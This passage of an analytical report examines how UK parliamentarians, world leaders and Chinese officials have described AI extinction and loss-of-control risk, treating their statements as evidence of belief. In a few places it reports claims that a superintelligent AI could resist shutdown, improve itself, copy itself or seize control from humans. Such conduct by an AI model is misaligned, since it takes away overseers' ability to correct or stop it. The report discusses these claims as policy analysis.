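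Labour's 2024 manifesto included the promise in the third paragraph, so Labour MPs could sign just to hold ministers to it. One supporter's LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), quoted only the sentence about regulation when describing the statement.

Summaries of the campaign often make stronger claims than its statement does. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* attributed to the cross-party campaign the view that superintelligent AI could be "the most perilous technological development since nuclear weapons". Those words are not in the statement, so signing it did not mean endorsing them.

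Signatories' own words are better evidence. Baroness Berger told Ahmed that superintelligence posed an existential risk, but also that Britain was "being left behind" in developing AI. For her, success would include both guardrails and serious investment in British AI. Baroness Kidron signed too, although she had told the Lords that the danger came from systems in which nobody was responsible, not from AI suddenly becoming clever. The Labour MP Alex Sobel went well beyond the statement when he wrote in PoliticsHome that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would resist shutdown, improve itself and make copies of itself.

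### How ControlAI gathered the names

ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians in September 2024 (November 2024, according to its website) and had given more than 140 briefings by February 2026. García Martínez, who led the work, first looked for members interested in AI but found this slow. Writing to politicians with no connection to the campaign, and following up until they replied, worked better than expected.

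The briefings relied heavily on other people's authority. García Martínez thought that an unknown adviser who asserted that AI could cause extinction would immediately have to prove it. The advisers instead showed members a 2023 statement on extinction risk and its list of signatories, and some members were surprised to see Bill Gates on it. Members who signed after seeing that list may have been trusting the signatories more than any argument about AI.

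The fullest figures come from an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, which a user called lgonza co-wrote. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support the campaign went on to sign. This figure excludes people who signed by email or before their meeting began. It also excludes everyone who ignored or declined an invitation, and lgonza doesn't say how many did.

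ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings by then. If each was with a different politician who had not yet signed, 48.5 percent would be about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so, more than a third of the total, would have come from politicians who signed without a briefing first. Some may already have been worried about AI, and others may have followed colleagues. lgonza estimates that constituents' emails account for only five to ten signatures.

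García Martínez had reported a rate of one in three after the first 70 or so briefings. If both rates were calculated the same way, about 60 percent of the politicians in later meetings signed. AI had improved by then, and the pitch probably had too, but MPs could also see dozens of colleagues' names on the list.

The share of all legislators who signed is much smaller. The 93 signatories at Westminster are about 6 percent of its roughly 1,450 MPs and peers. lgonza gives 8.9 percent of "all parliamentarians", apparently by dividing all 125 signatories by the membership of Westminster alone. In the three devolved legislatures, which had 279 seats between them until May 2026, the share was about 11 percent. This higher share doesn't show that devolved members were more worried, because they made up about a sixth of the legislators but attended nearly a third of the first 70 briefings.

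### What the briefers heard

Most of the parliamentarians García Martínez met knew little about AI, and their party was a poor predictor of how a meeting would go. Their objections are useful evidence because legislators who don't expect a catastrophe seldom explain why in public. One thought that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, "the board will stop it". Others suspected that chief executives were exaggerating to attract investment. A staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Some parliamentarians were fatalistic, pointing out that nobody had even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet.

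These are campaigners' accounts of people who agreed to meet them. The evaluation isn't independent either, because lgonza and the co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found. They also let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose all this, and conclude that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

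Politicians with an interest in AI were probably more likely to accept a briefing, so if even they knew little, the rest of Parliament probably knew less. The lack of a party difference is a less reliable finding, because if worried members of every party accepted and sceptics declined, the parties would look alike in the briefings even if they differed greatly overall.

Campaigners also have reason to remember staff predicting that nobody would sign a text containing "extinction", because such a prediction makes their success more impressive. But the list of signatories is public, so anyone can check that the prediction was wrong.

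### What it costs to sign

lgonza rates signing as a fairly demanding request, because politicians publicly support specific and somewhat controversial rules on a technical subject. When the campaign began, lgonza could find only one sitting legislator anywhere in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. The first British supporters therefore had little company if journalists mocked them.

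However, the rating is weak evidence of how risky signing was. lgonza gave the same "high" rating to a pledge on Palestinian rights that 1,152 councillors signed online in two months. ControlAI's statement is also easy to defend, since an MP can point to Nobel laureates or to Labour's manifesto. It doesn't commit anyone to a particular vote, and peers don't face election. The risk also fell as the list grew, so the first few dozen signatures are better evidence of belief than the last few dozen.

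Serving ministers cannot normally sign a campaign that presses their own government to act, so their absence doesn't show that they disagree. Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative minister for AI, signed after leaving office.

### Signatures in other countries

The legislator lgonza found was Ted Lieu, the California Democrat, who signed the 2023 statement that ControlAI's advisers later showed to British MPs. Its single sentence is that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lieu therefore endorsed the claim itself, whereas ControlAI's supporters endorsed a statement reporting that others had made it. Lieu, who has a computer science degree, also signed early. A year later he was still concerned about existential risks, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, and was working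 on a rule to keep a human involved in any decision to launch nuclear weapons. However, the 2023 statement gives no probability of extinction, so someone who put the chance at 1 percent could sign it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The political signatories included Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. All three had left office, which gave them more freedom to speak. The statement's introduction lists concerns ranging from people losing their economic role to human extinction, so a signature doesn't show which of these worried the signatory.

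On 13 May 2026, 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), is mainly about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, most still unpatched. The members asked for a plan to handle such discoveries and a process for spotting sudden jumps in what AI can do, including its ability to help build its successors. They did not mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction.

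They also avoided taking a position on timelines, writing that agencies must be ready regardless of "how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance". That made it easier for people with very different views to sign. Both Lieu and Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had told colleagues not to worry about evil robots, signed. The letter shows that 35 members took rapid progress in AI seriously enough to want a plan, but not that they were all alarmed about AGI.

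ControlAI's Canadian *Campaign Statement* asks the government to negotiate an international ban on superintelligence. Martin Champoux signed it "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois". His signature is evidence of the party's position, but the other MPs may never have read the text.

### From a signature to a bill

Some British signatories also backed legislation. On 18 March 2026 Sobel proposed an amendment, which he had worked on with ControlAI, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and require a report on the causes of such emergencies, which would have to consider superintelligence. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it, including Labour's John McDonnell and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne.

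About 46 MPs had signed the statement by May, so even if all 11 of the amendment's co-sponsors were among them, roughly three-quarters of the signatories did not co-sponsor it. Some may have objected to the amendment, but others may never have been asked. Co-sponsoring it also doesn't show that an MP fears superintelligence, because the emergencies it covers include large-scale disruption to infrastructure, which human hackers using AI could cause.

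On 8 September Sobel went further and used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives backbenchers a few minutes to argue for a proposal, to introduce a bill banning superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that breaking the ban could bring large fines or imprisonment, and that the government would have to seek a global ban.

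The bill defines superintelligence partly by its ability to overcome the human authorities responsible for security. An MP who thought no such system could exist would lose nothing by supporting a ban. But the bill would also introduce monitoring and restrictions for the precursors of superintelligence, which could affect companies long before anyone built it. Support for those restrictions is better evidence of concern, because a sceptic would see them only as a cost to the industry. That cost is still mostly hypothetical, since bills of this kind very rarely become law.

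On the day the bill was introduced, the government said it would not back it, though it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to change course. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

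This letter is stronger evidence of belief than the original statement. Its signatories asked for a ban instead of regulation, and those from Labour openly disagreed with their own government. That was easier for McDonnell, a frequent rebel, than for an MP hoping to become a minister. The letter also appeared three days after Jacob Coxon's warning, so some signatories may have been responding to the news. Sobel was not, because he had announced his bill in July.

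Other supporters have kept pressing the issue in Parliament. Davies reported in November that Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, wanted to act "while we still can" (*Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, 2026). On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), a position that both supporters and opponents of Sobel's ban could accept.

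## Heads of government and UN leaders on extinction risk

Rishi Sunak warned in October 2023 that people could lose control of AI, as Andy Burnham later did as prime minister. Several world leaders had begun to mention extinction a few months before Sunak's warning. Staff usually draft leaders' speeches, so the speeches are weak evidence of what leaders themselves believe. The wording still shows whether a leader is asserting that AI could end humanity, reporting that experts fear it, or only listing extreme risks among a summit's topics.

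### Borrowed warnings in 2023

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society in London, Rishi Sunak (2023) warned that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely through superintelligence. He also quoted the 2023 experts' statement, whose signatories included Ted Lieu, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He then said that people did not need to be "losing sleep over" this right now, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

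Sunak said himself that a loss of control was possible, but he attributed the claim about extinction to others. He gave no date or probability, and "most unlikely" could mean one in 50 or one in a million. He argued for acting because the consequences would be very serious and many of the biggest developers were worried.

The headline of The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) presented the warning as Sunak's own and the two risks as equally large. The experts had asked only for the same kind of priority, and a government can prioritise several dangers while thinking one of them much less likely than the others.

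There is some reason to think Sunak was sincere. He said the speech he really wanted to give was about AI's opportunities, and he published the government's analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. But he was also about to host a summit on AI safety, which gave him a reason to present the risks as serious.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had read the same sentence to the European Parliament six weeks earlier (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, 2023). She introduced it by warning of AI's "very real threats", which suggests she took it seriously, but she attributed the claim about extinction to the experts rather than making it herself. She gave no timeline, saying only that AI was moving faster than its developers had anticipated. Both leaders also proposed an expert panel like the one on climate change.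 Because they relied on the same statement, their agreement about the risk adds little evidence.

Joe Biden also relayed other people's fears when he told Air Force Academy graduates in June 2023 that some of the leading AI scientists he had met were very worried about AI overtaking human thinking and planning. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told reporters that month that experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and he urged the world to take them seriously. Like the Independent's headline writer, he presented the two threats as comparable in size, when the experts had said that both should be priorities.

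Quoting scientists' warnings is safer for a leader than agreeing with them, because the leader can blame the scientists if the warnings later look foolish. These speeches are therefore only weak evidence that the speakers believed the warnings.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on the first day of Sunak's summit. They agreed that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and that substantial risks might come from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The text does not mention extinction, AGI or superintelligence.

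It doesn't define "catastrophic" either. One government could have been thinking of a cyberattack that shut down hospitals and another of a pandemic that killed 10 million people. "Potential" sets no minimum probability, so a government that thought the chance was one in 10,000 could sign without contradicting itself.

Sunak (2023) described the result in stronger terms in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. He said that the participants had discussed everything from bias to "the most extreme risks of even losing control of AI completely", and called the declaration the first international statement about "the nature of all those risks". But governments had agreed only on "issues of control", which could cover a chatbot that ignores an instruction. Sunak did not mention extinction in this speech, although he had quoted the experts on it a week earlier.

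The UK Government listed Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda among the countries that endorsed the declaration. The declaration also promised attention to the digital divide and support for developing countries that want to build their own AI capacity. A government that attended mainly for those promises had little reason to object to a sentence about catastrophe, so its endorsement is weak evidence that its leaders feared a catastrophe.

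At the next summit, in May 2024, a smaller group, the leaders of ten countries and the EU, agreed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), which put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. None of the leaders was from Africa or Latin America. Sunak and Biden were still in office, so the move away from a single focus on safety began before Donald Trump returned to the White House.

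### Diplomats on the same day

The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. Diplomats who speak on the same day have seen the same news, so differences between their speeches more likely reflect their governments' positions than new evidence. Guterres told the Council that AI's creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks, again reporting what others believed.

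The governments' representatives had different concerns. Jeffrey DeLaurentis of the United States focused on states that might use AI to censor or repress people. Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy doubted that the Council should discuss the subject and wanted specialists to study it first. China's ambassador warned against AI becoming a runaway horse, and Ecuador's ambassador opposed the militarisation of AI.

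Mozambique's ambassador, Pedro Comissário Afonso, addressed existential risk more directly, saying that governments should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed such a risk. This did not commit Mozambique to any view of the existing evidence. A country without large AI companies also has little to lose from a treaty restraining them, so his statement is better evidence of Mozambique's interests than of how likely its government thought a catastrophe was.

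By the Council's debate on 24 September 2025, the American position had changed more than the others. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected centralised international control of AI. His objection was about who should govern AI, and someone could share it while thinking a loss of control quite likely. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, who chaired the debate, borrowed Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub, which might grow up to be dangerous. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, warned that AI could make wars easier to start and leave leaders less time to decide. His concern was understandable four months after Pakistan's conflict with India, and it does not depend on AGI.

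### Opportunity and investment in 2025

The change in leaders' language was clearest at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. JD Vance, the American vice president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The speech does not show how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

In an interview that May, Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read a scenario, co-written by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which AI companies build superintelligence within a few years. He didn't endorse or dismiss it. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on. His answer suggests that he had thought about loss of control, even though he had told the Paris audience that he was there to talk about something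 else.

Emmanuel Macron, the French president and summit host, mainly promoted 109 billion euros of planned investment in French AI. In that message, he neither claimed that AI could cause extinction nor reported that others feared it. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and the summit's co-chair, acknowledged that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but reassured them that only humans hold the key to their shared future.

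The British government did not fully join the turn. It refused to sign the summit's declaration, partly because it thought the text didn't adequately address national security, although the United States refused too. Only days later, Peter Kyle said in Munich that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

Von der Leyen made the most specific forecast of any leader in that period. In May 2025, she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but "now we expect this to happen already next year" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). She stated this timeline on behalf of the Commission and did not attribute it to experts.

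"Approach" is vague, and a system could come close to human reasoning without being AGI. Von der Leyen also made the remark while arguing that the EU, which had fixed 90 percent of its budget in advance, needed more freedom to respond to surprises such as floods, invasions and new technology. An expected date that had moved about 24 years earlier was a good example of such a surprise. She didn't mention any danger from such a system, though she had in 2023, without giving a date.

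The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the Commission for the evidence behind the forecast. About three months later, the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four experts, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The experts were Yoshua Bengio, an academic, and the heads of three companies that sell AI or the chips it needs: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

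More than 70 scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the forecast, accusing her of promoting "AI hype" (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) reported over 200 signatories later that November. The signatories objected partly to her sources. Executives who need investors do have a reason to predict rapid progress, but their forecasts can still be accurate. In September 2026, within the year she had named, OpenAI's president said that the company's Astra model might qualify as AGI.

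By autumn 2025, von der Leyen was talking about AI mainly as something Europe needed to build. In her State of the Union speech that September, she called European AI "crucial for our independence" and promoted large computing centres for training models, as heise online's *Resilience 2.0* reported. Six days later, she said that making Europe a leading AI continent was the mission of the next decade, according to MLex's *Making EU a leader in AI is mission of next decade* (2025).

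### After the summer of 2026

In June 2026, von der Leyen was still emphasizing access to AI, after the US government had forced Anthropic to block foreign users from its latest models. She said at a G7 summit in Evian that Europeans should be able to "safely use the best AI models", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*. After the hacking incidents that summer, the EU announced a team of 38 people to deal with AI risks (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*). This shows more attention to the risks, but not how likely von der Leyen thinks extinction is.

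On 16 September, Guterres went further and named loss of control over AI among the existential threats humanity now faces, according to Sputnik's *Guterres Names AI Control-Loss Among Current Existential Threats Facing Humanity* (2026). RIA Novosti, also a Russian state outlet, had reported the remarks 27 minutes earlier in *Генсек ООН предупредил, чем может обернуться потеря контроля над ИИ* (2026). It said that loss of control "could become" an existential threat, which describes a possible danger rather than a present one. In both versions, Guterres was speaking for himself, not quoting AI's creators as he had in 2023.

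He was more cautious in his final speech to the General Assembly six days later. He said AI's power was "racing ahead of our ability to understand its full consequences", but that the main threat was the lack of accountability and oversight, not the technology itself. Moyo (2026), in *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*, also reported him saying that he had warned about AI almost a decade earlier. That warning was about jobs, security and society, so it doesn't show that he already feared losing control of AI.

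Trump rejected the warnings. On 14 September, six days after Jacob Coxon's post, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It was his third day in a row of arguing against new safety rules, according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026). *Trump Says AI Doesn’t Need More Guardrails* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that he had also compared the safety concerns to "HOAXES and SCAMS" from his first term. A week later he mocked people who had said "We'll all be dead" and promised to speed up work on "super intelligence", according to *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (Raw Story, 2026).

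These posts are the clearest denial by any head of government, but they don't deny every danger. Trump also claimed that his administration had stopped people in AI from doing bad things and that it had "tremendous" legal power over the companies. He would have no need to make those claims if he thought AI was harmless. He gave no date for superintelligence, but wanting to speed it up implies that he thinks companies can build it.

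Burnham took nearly the opposite position on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office quoted him as saying that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" as AI advanced towards systems that could build themselves without human control. He told MPs that this prospect, known as recursive self-improvement, had come much closer in recent months, but he didn't say when it might arrive. His office's announcement does not mention extinction.

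Burnham relied on experts, but he also endorsed the warning himself. He read MPs part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute also told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of the exchange, in which Burnham said he did not want to alarm anybody. Sunak had offered a similar reassurance, and Burnham credited him with setting up the institute.

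Burnham's wording was a little stronger when he spoke without a script. In the official text, the world is approaching a tipping point, but ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quoted him telling MPs that "we're at the tipping point" and that AI could become a technology that does "significant harm". The difference is small, and "significant harm" falls well short of extinction, but it is slight evidence that he didn't think the scripted line was exaggerated.

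The table compares what leaders said on particular occasions.

| Leader | Occasion | Extinction or loss of control | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | June 2023 | Reported that scientists feared AI overtaking human thinking | None |
| von der Leyen | September 2023 | Reported experts' warning about extinction | None |
| Sunak | 26 October 2023 | Asserted an unlikely risk of losing control and reported the warning about extinction | None |
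| Sunak | 2 November 2023 | Named loss of control | None |
| Vance | February 2025 | Set safety aside as a topic | None |
| Modi | February 2025 | Reported a fear of superior machines, then offered reassurance | None |
| von der Leyen | May 2025 | Not mentioned | Asserted that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026 |
| Guterres | 16 September 2026 | Asserted that loss of control is, or could become, an existential threat | None |
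| Trump | September 2026 | Denied that the warnings were justified | None |
| Burnham | November 2026 | Asserted that AI could outpace human control | Self-improving AI is "a lot closer", with no date |

### Changed minds or changed incentives

Leaders may have talked less about extinction in 2025 because they had come to think it less likely, or because they had less to gain from mentioning it. Part of the change also came from turnover, since Sunak and Biden had left office and Vance had not been a leader in 2023. The difference between Sunak's speech and Vance's therefore can't show that either man changed his mind.

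Von der Leyen is a better test because she held the same office throughout. If she had become less worried about extinction, one might expect her to have pushed back her timeline or explained why AI now seemed safer. Instead she brought the timeline forward and didn't mention safety in that passage. She gave no sign of having concluded that powerful AI would be safe, although someone could believe that and still expect it soon.

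Her emphasis fits what she was asking for each time, so the differences between the three speeches may not reflect a change in her views. In 2023 she wanted the European Parliament to finish the AI Act and other governments to join a global panel, and a warning about extinction helped her case. In May 2025 she wanted a flexible budget, and a startling forecast helped. That September she wanted investment in European AI, and independence was a better argument for that than danger.

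Guterres's record also fits the incentives explanation. He kept warning about AI in 2025, telling the World Economic Forum in Davos that January that its ungoverned growth, like the climate crisis, threatened to upend life as people knew it. His incentives to give such warnings had hardly changed, since he had no voters or AI industry to please and the UN has most to offer on problems that no country can solve alone. But he would have said the same thing if he were simply still worried.

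Trump's position is harder to explain as an attempt to win votes. Schwartz noted that it contrasted with the views of many voters before the midterms, and that nearly half of Americans in a March Gallup poll strongly opposed data centres in their area. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were also calling for a slowdown, so he wasn't just repeating what the largest AI companies wanted. Speaking against popular opinion is some evidence that he meant it. But he had spent his term promoting AI as a race against China, and accepting the warnings would have meant admitting that the race might be dangerous.

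Trump's earlier remarks don't settle whether he changed his mind. As a candidate in February 2024, he told Fox Business that AI might be the most dangerous thing of all. But he was mainly talking about faked videos, and a person can fear those and still think the risk of extinction is a hoax.

Burnham's motives are especially hard to separate because new evidence and new incentives arrived together in 2026. He cited the institute's letter and said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He also told Byrne that people in the leading AI companies had said "intervention is needed". A prime minister who had feared driving those companies abroad now had less to lose by speaking out. Less than three months earlier, his government had refused to support a ban on superintelligence. Either the evidence or the companies' change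 of attitude could explain his stronger language.

On the whole, incentives explain the change in 2025 better than changes in belief do, but that conclusion rests mostly on von der Leyen. Burnham may provide a better test. He has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that November. In Fearon's terms, this ties his hands slightly, because a summit without an agreement would embarrass him. If he keeps pressing for strict rules after Washington or the AI companies object, that will be much stronger evidence of what he believes than anything he told MPs in November.

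## Chinese leaders and officials on loss of control

Andy Burnham told British MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. Eleven days earlier, China's president, Xi Jinping, had said almost the same to Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Burnham was answering questions and could go beyond his script, but Chinese leaders rarely do that in public because the Communist Party clears their speeches, and the official summaries of them, before publication. These texts are good evidence of what the leadership has agreed to say about AI but much weaker evidence of what Xi believes. Specialists disagree about how worried he is.

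### How to read cleared wording

The Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, holds a study session roughly every six weeks. An outside expert gives a lecture, the members discuss it and Xi makes a speech. Xinhua, the state news agency, then publishes a summary. Its summary of the 25 April 2025 session on AI, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), says that members "engaged in discussion" but reports only Xi's views.

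Chinese officials repeat Xi's phrases. In *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*, Sun (2026) quoted Xi at a UN meeting in Xi'an on the need to keep AI under human control at all times. Like the line that Lloyd and Narayan both gave Parliament, the quotation is not evidence of the speaker's own view. Sun's choice of example is slightly more informative. Sun mentioned AI models that could reportedly attack critical infrastructure, which is mainly a worry about misuse, and left out Xi's call to prevent loss of control.

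New wording is better evidence because somebody had to propose it and senior people had to accept it. It suggests that something changed, though the change could be in the leaders' beliefs, their diplomacy or their plans for regulation.

If the official summary of a speech doesn't mention loss of control, that is only weak evidence that the speaker didn't. On 30 January 2026 Xi spoke to the Politburo about "future industries" such as fusion energy and brain-computer interfaces. According to the official summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), he said that China should "guard against related risks". Four months later the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published the speech itself. The Chinese text on the news site Huanqiu lists those risks, and the first is technology going out of control (技术失控), which the summary didn't mention.

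The phrase applied to every industry he had discussed, so it doesn't show a particular fear of AI. The leadership was willing to print it in May, but officials may have edited the speech before publishing it, so the Politburo may not have heard the phrase in January.

### From "unprecedented risks" to "loss of control"

Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that drivers cannot accelerate with confidence unless they have control of the brakes. The comparison is an argument for AI safety, but also for developing AI faster once safety measures work.

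Three months later, at the Politburo session on AI, Xi said the technology brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". He called for systems to monitor it, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Chinese leaders had never before called AI's risks unprecedented, according to Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI, writing in a *Forum* on the session published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. The summary of the session also gave safety a paragraph instead of the usual sentence or two.

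But Xi named no specific danger. Wagner and Zhou pointed out that China's existing rules mostly concerned political content, privacy and bias, and he could have had those in mind. They also noted that the National Emergency Response Plan, revised that February, referred to similar mechanisms. Such planning shows that officials think an AI emergency is possible, but the emergency they have in mind could be an AI-assisted attack on a power grid rather than a system that resists shutdown.

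Some of the terms are also hard to translate. 安全 can mean "safe" or "secure", and the April summary uses 可控 ("controllable") in two senses. Xi wanted AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and he also wanted "autonomously controllable" chips and software, meaning ones that don't depend on foreign suppliers.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University observed in the same forum that the summary did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models. Zheng Nanning, the expert who lectured the Politburo, specialised in computer vision and pattern recognition. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that China expected to compete by using AI across its economy rather than by racing to AGI. The choice of lecturer slightly supports Loke's view, but the January 2026 speech shows that a summary can leave out a lot.

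Technical bodies had already been more explicit. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. A revision in September 2025 made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. The framework shows that the idea was acceptable in official documents, but not that the Politburo had discussed it.

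Premier Li Qiang focused on cooperation and access to AI, rather than loss of control, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation, according to CGTN's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance* (2025). He also warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and complained of a shortage of chips. The news report *China calls for global AI cooperation* mentions the "potential loss of technological control" soon after quoting him, but those are the reporter's words.

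Xi's own language became stronger on 8 July 2026, when he told Chinese scientists that AI's nature as a "double-edged sword" was increasingly apparent. The consultancy Trivium China thought his tone had moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong" (*Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks*, 2026).

Nine days later, Xi gave the opening speech at that year's World AI Conference, published as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He said countries should ensure AI is "always under human control" and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese version of the second phrase is more urgent, saying that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve those measures. Xi also compared AI to a fine steed that should gallop both fast and steadily, a calmer image than the runaway horse China's ambassador described to the UN Security Council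 in 2023.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, called it Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Xi spoke four days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, so he was not responding to that announcement. Arcesati also noted his distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks. Inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design, which would be closer than misuse to Western researchers' fears.

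In these remarks, Xi doesn't give a date for AGI or mention human extinction. In *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*, Xi (2026) listed the fields that would be the main focus for new industries under the five-year plan that began in 2026. The list includes "embodied intelligence", or AI in robots and other machines, but not AGI. This is weak evidence about when leaders expect AGI, since they could have left it out because they think it is decades away or because they don't consider it an industry.

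People in China can discuss superintelligence publicly. In July 2026, academics at Fudan University in Shanghai published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang et al., 2026), a report whose title refers to risk in "the age of superintelligence". It lists, among others, an expert from the China Electronics Standardization Institute. Xi could therefore presumably have used the word "superintelligence" if he had wanted to.

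### Two accounts of each summit

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After the other two meetings, the two sides emphasised different things.

| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
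|---|---|---|
| Washington, 24 September | Both leaders want dialogue, and people must keep AI under human control | The leaders agreed on a channel for AI safety and on the term "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | The two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |

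In Washington, Xi said publicly that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). He had already used the phrase in Shanghai two months before the summit, and it is broad enough for almost any government to accept.

Hours before the talks, Trump posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". The Chinese account of the talks quoted Trump as saying that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had published no account of its own by the next morning. Each side described the other's leader as holding a view close to its own, which is a reason to treat such accounts mainly as evidence about the government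 that wrote them.

The White House later said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so American officials who use the term don't necessarily mean systems that greatly exceed humans. China's English account of the November meeting still used "artificial intelligence".

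The agreement on military decisions is known only from the American side. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, announced it on television the day after the Shenzhen meeting and counted it among the trip's major achievements. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that superintelligence should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), covers AI in one sentence and does not mention the armed forces.

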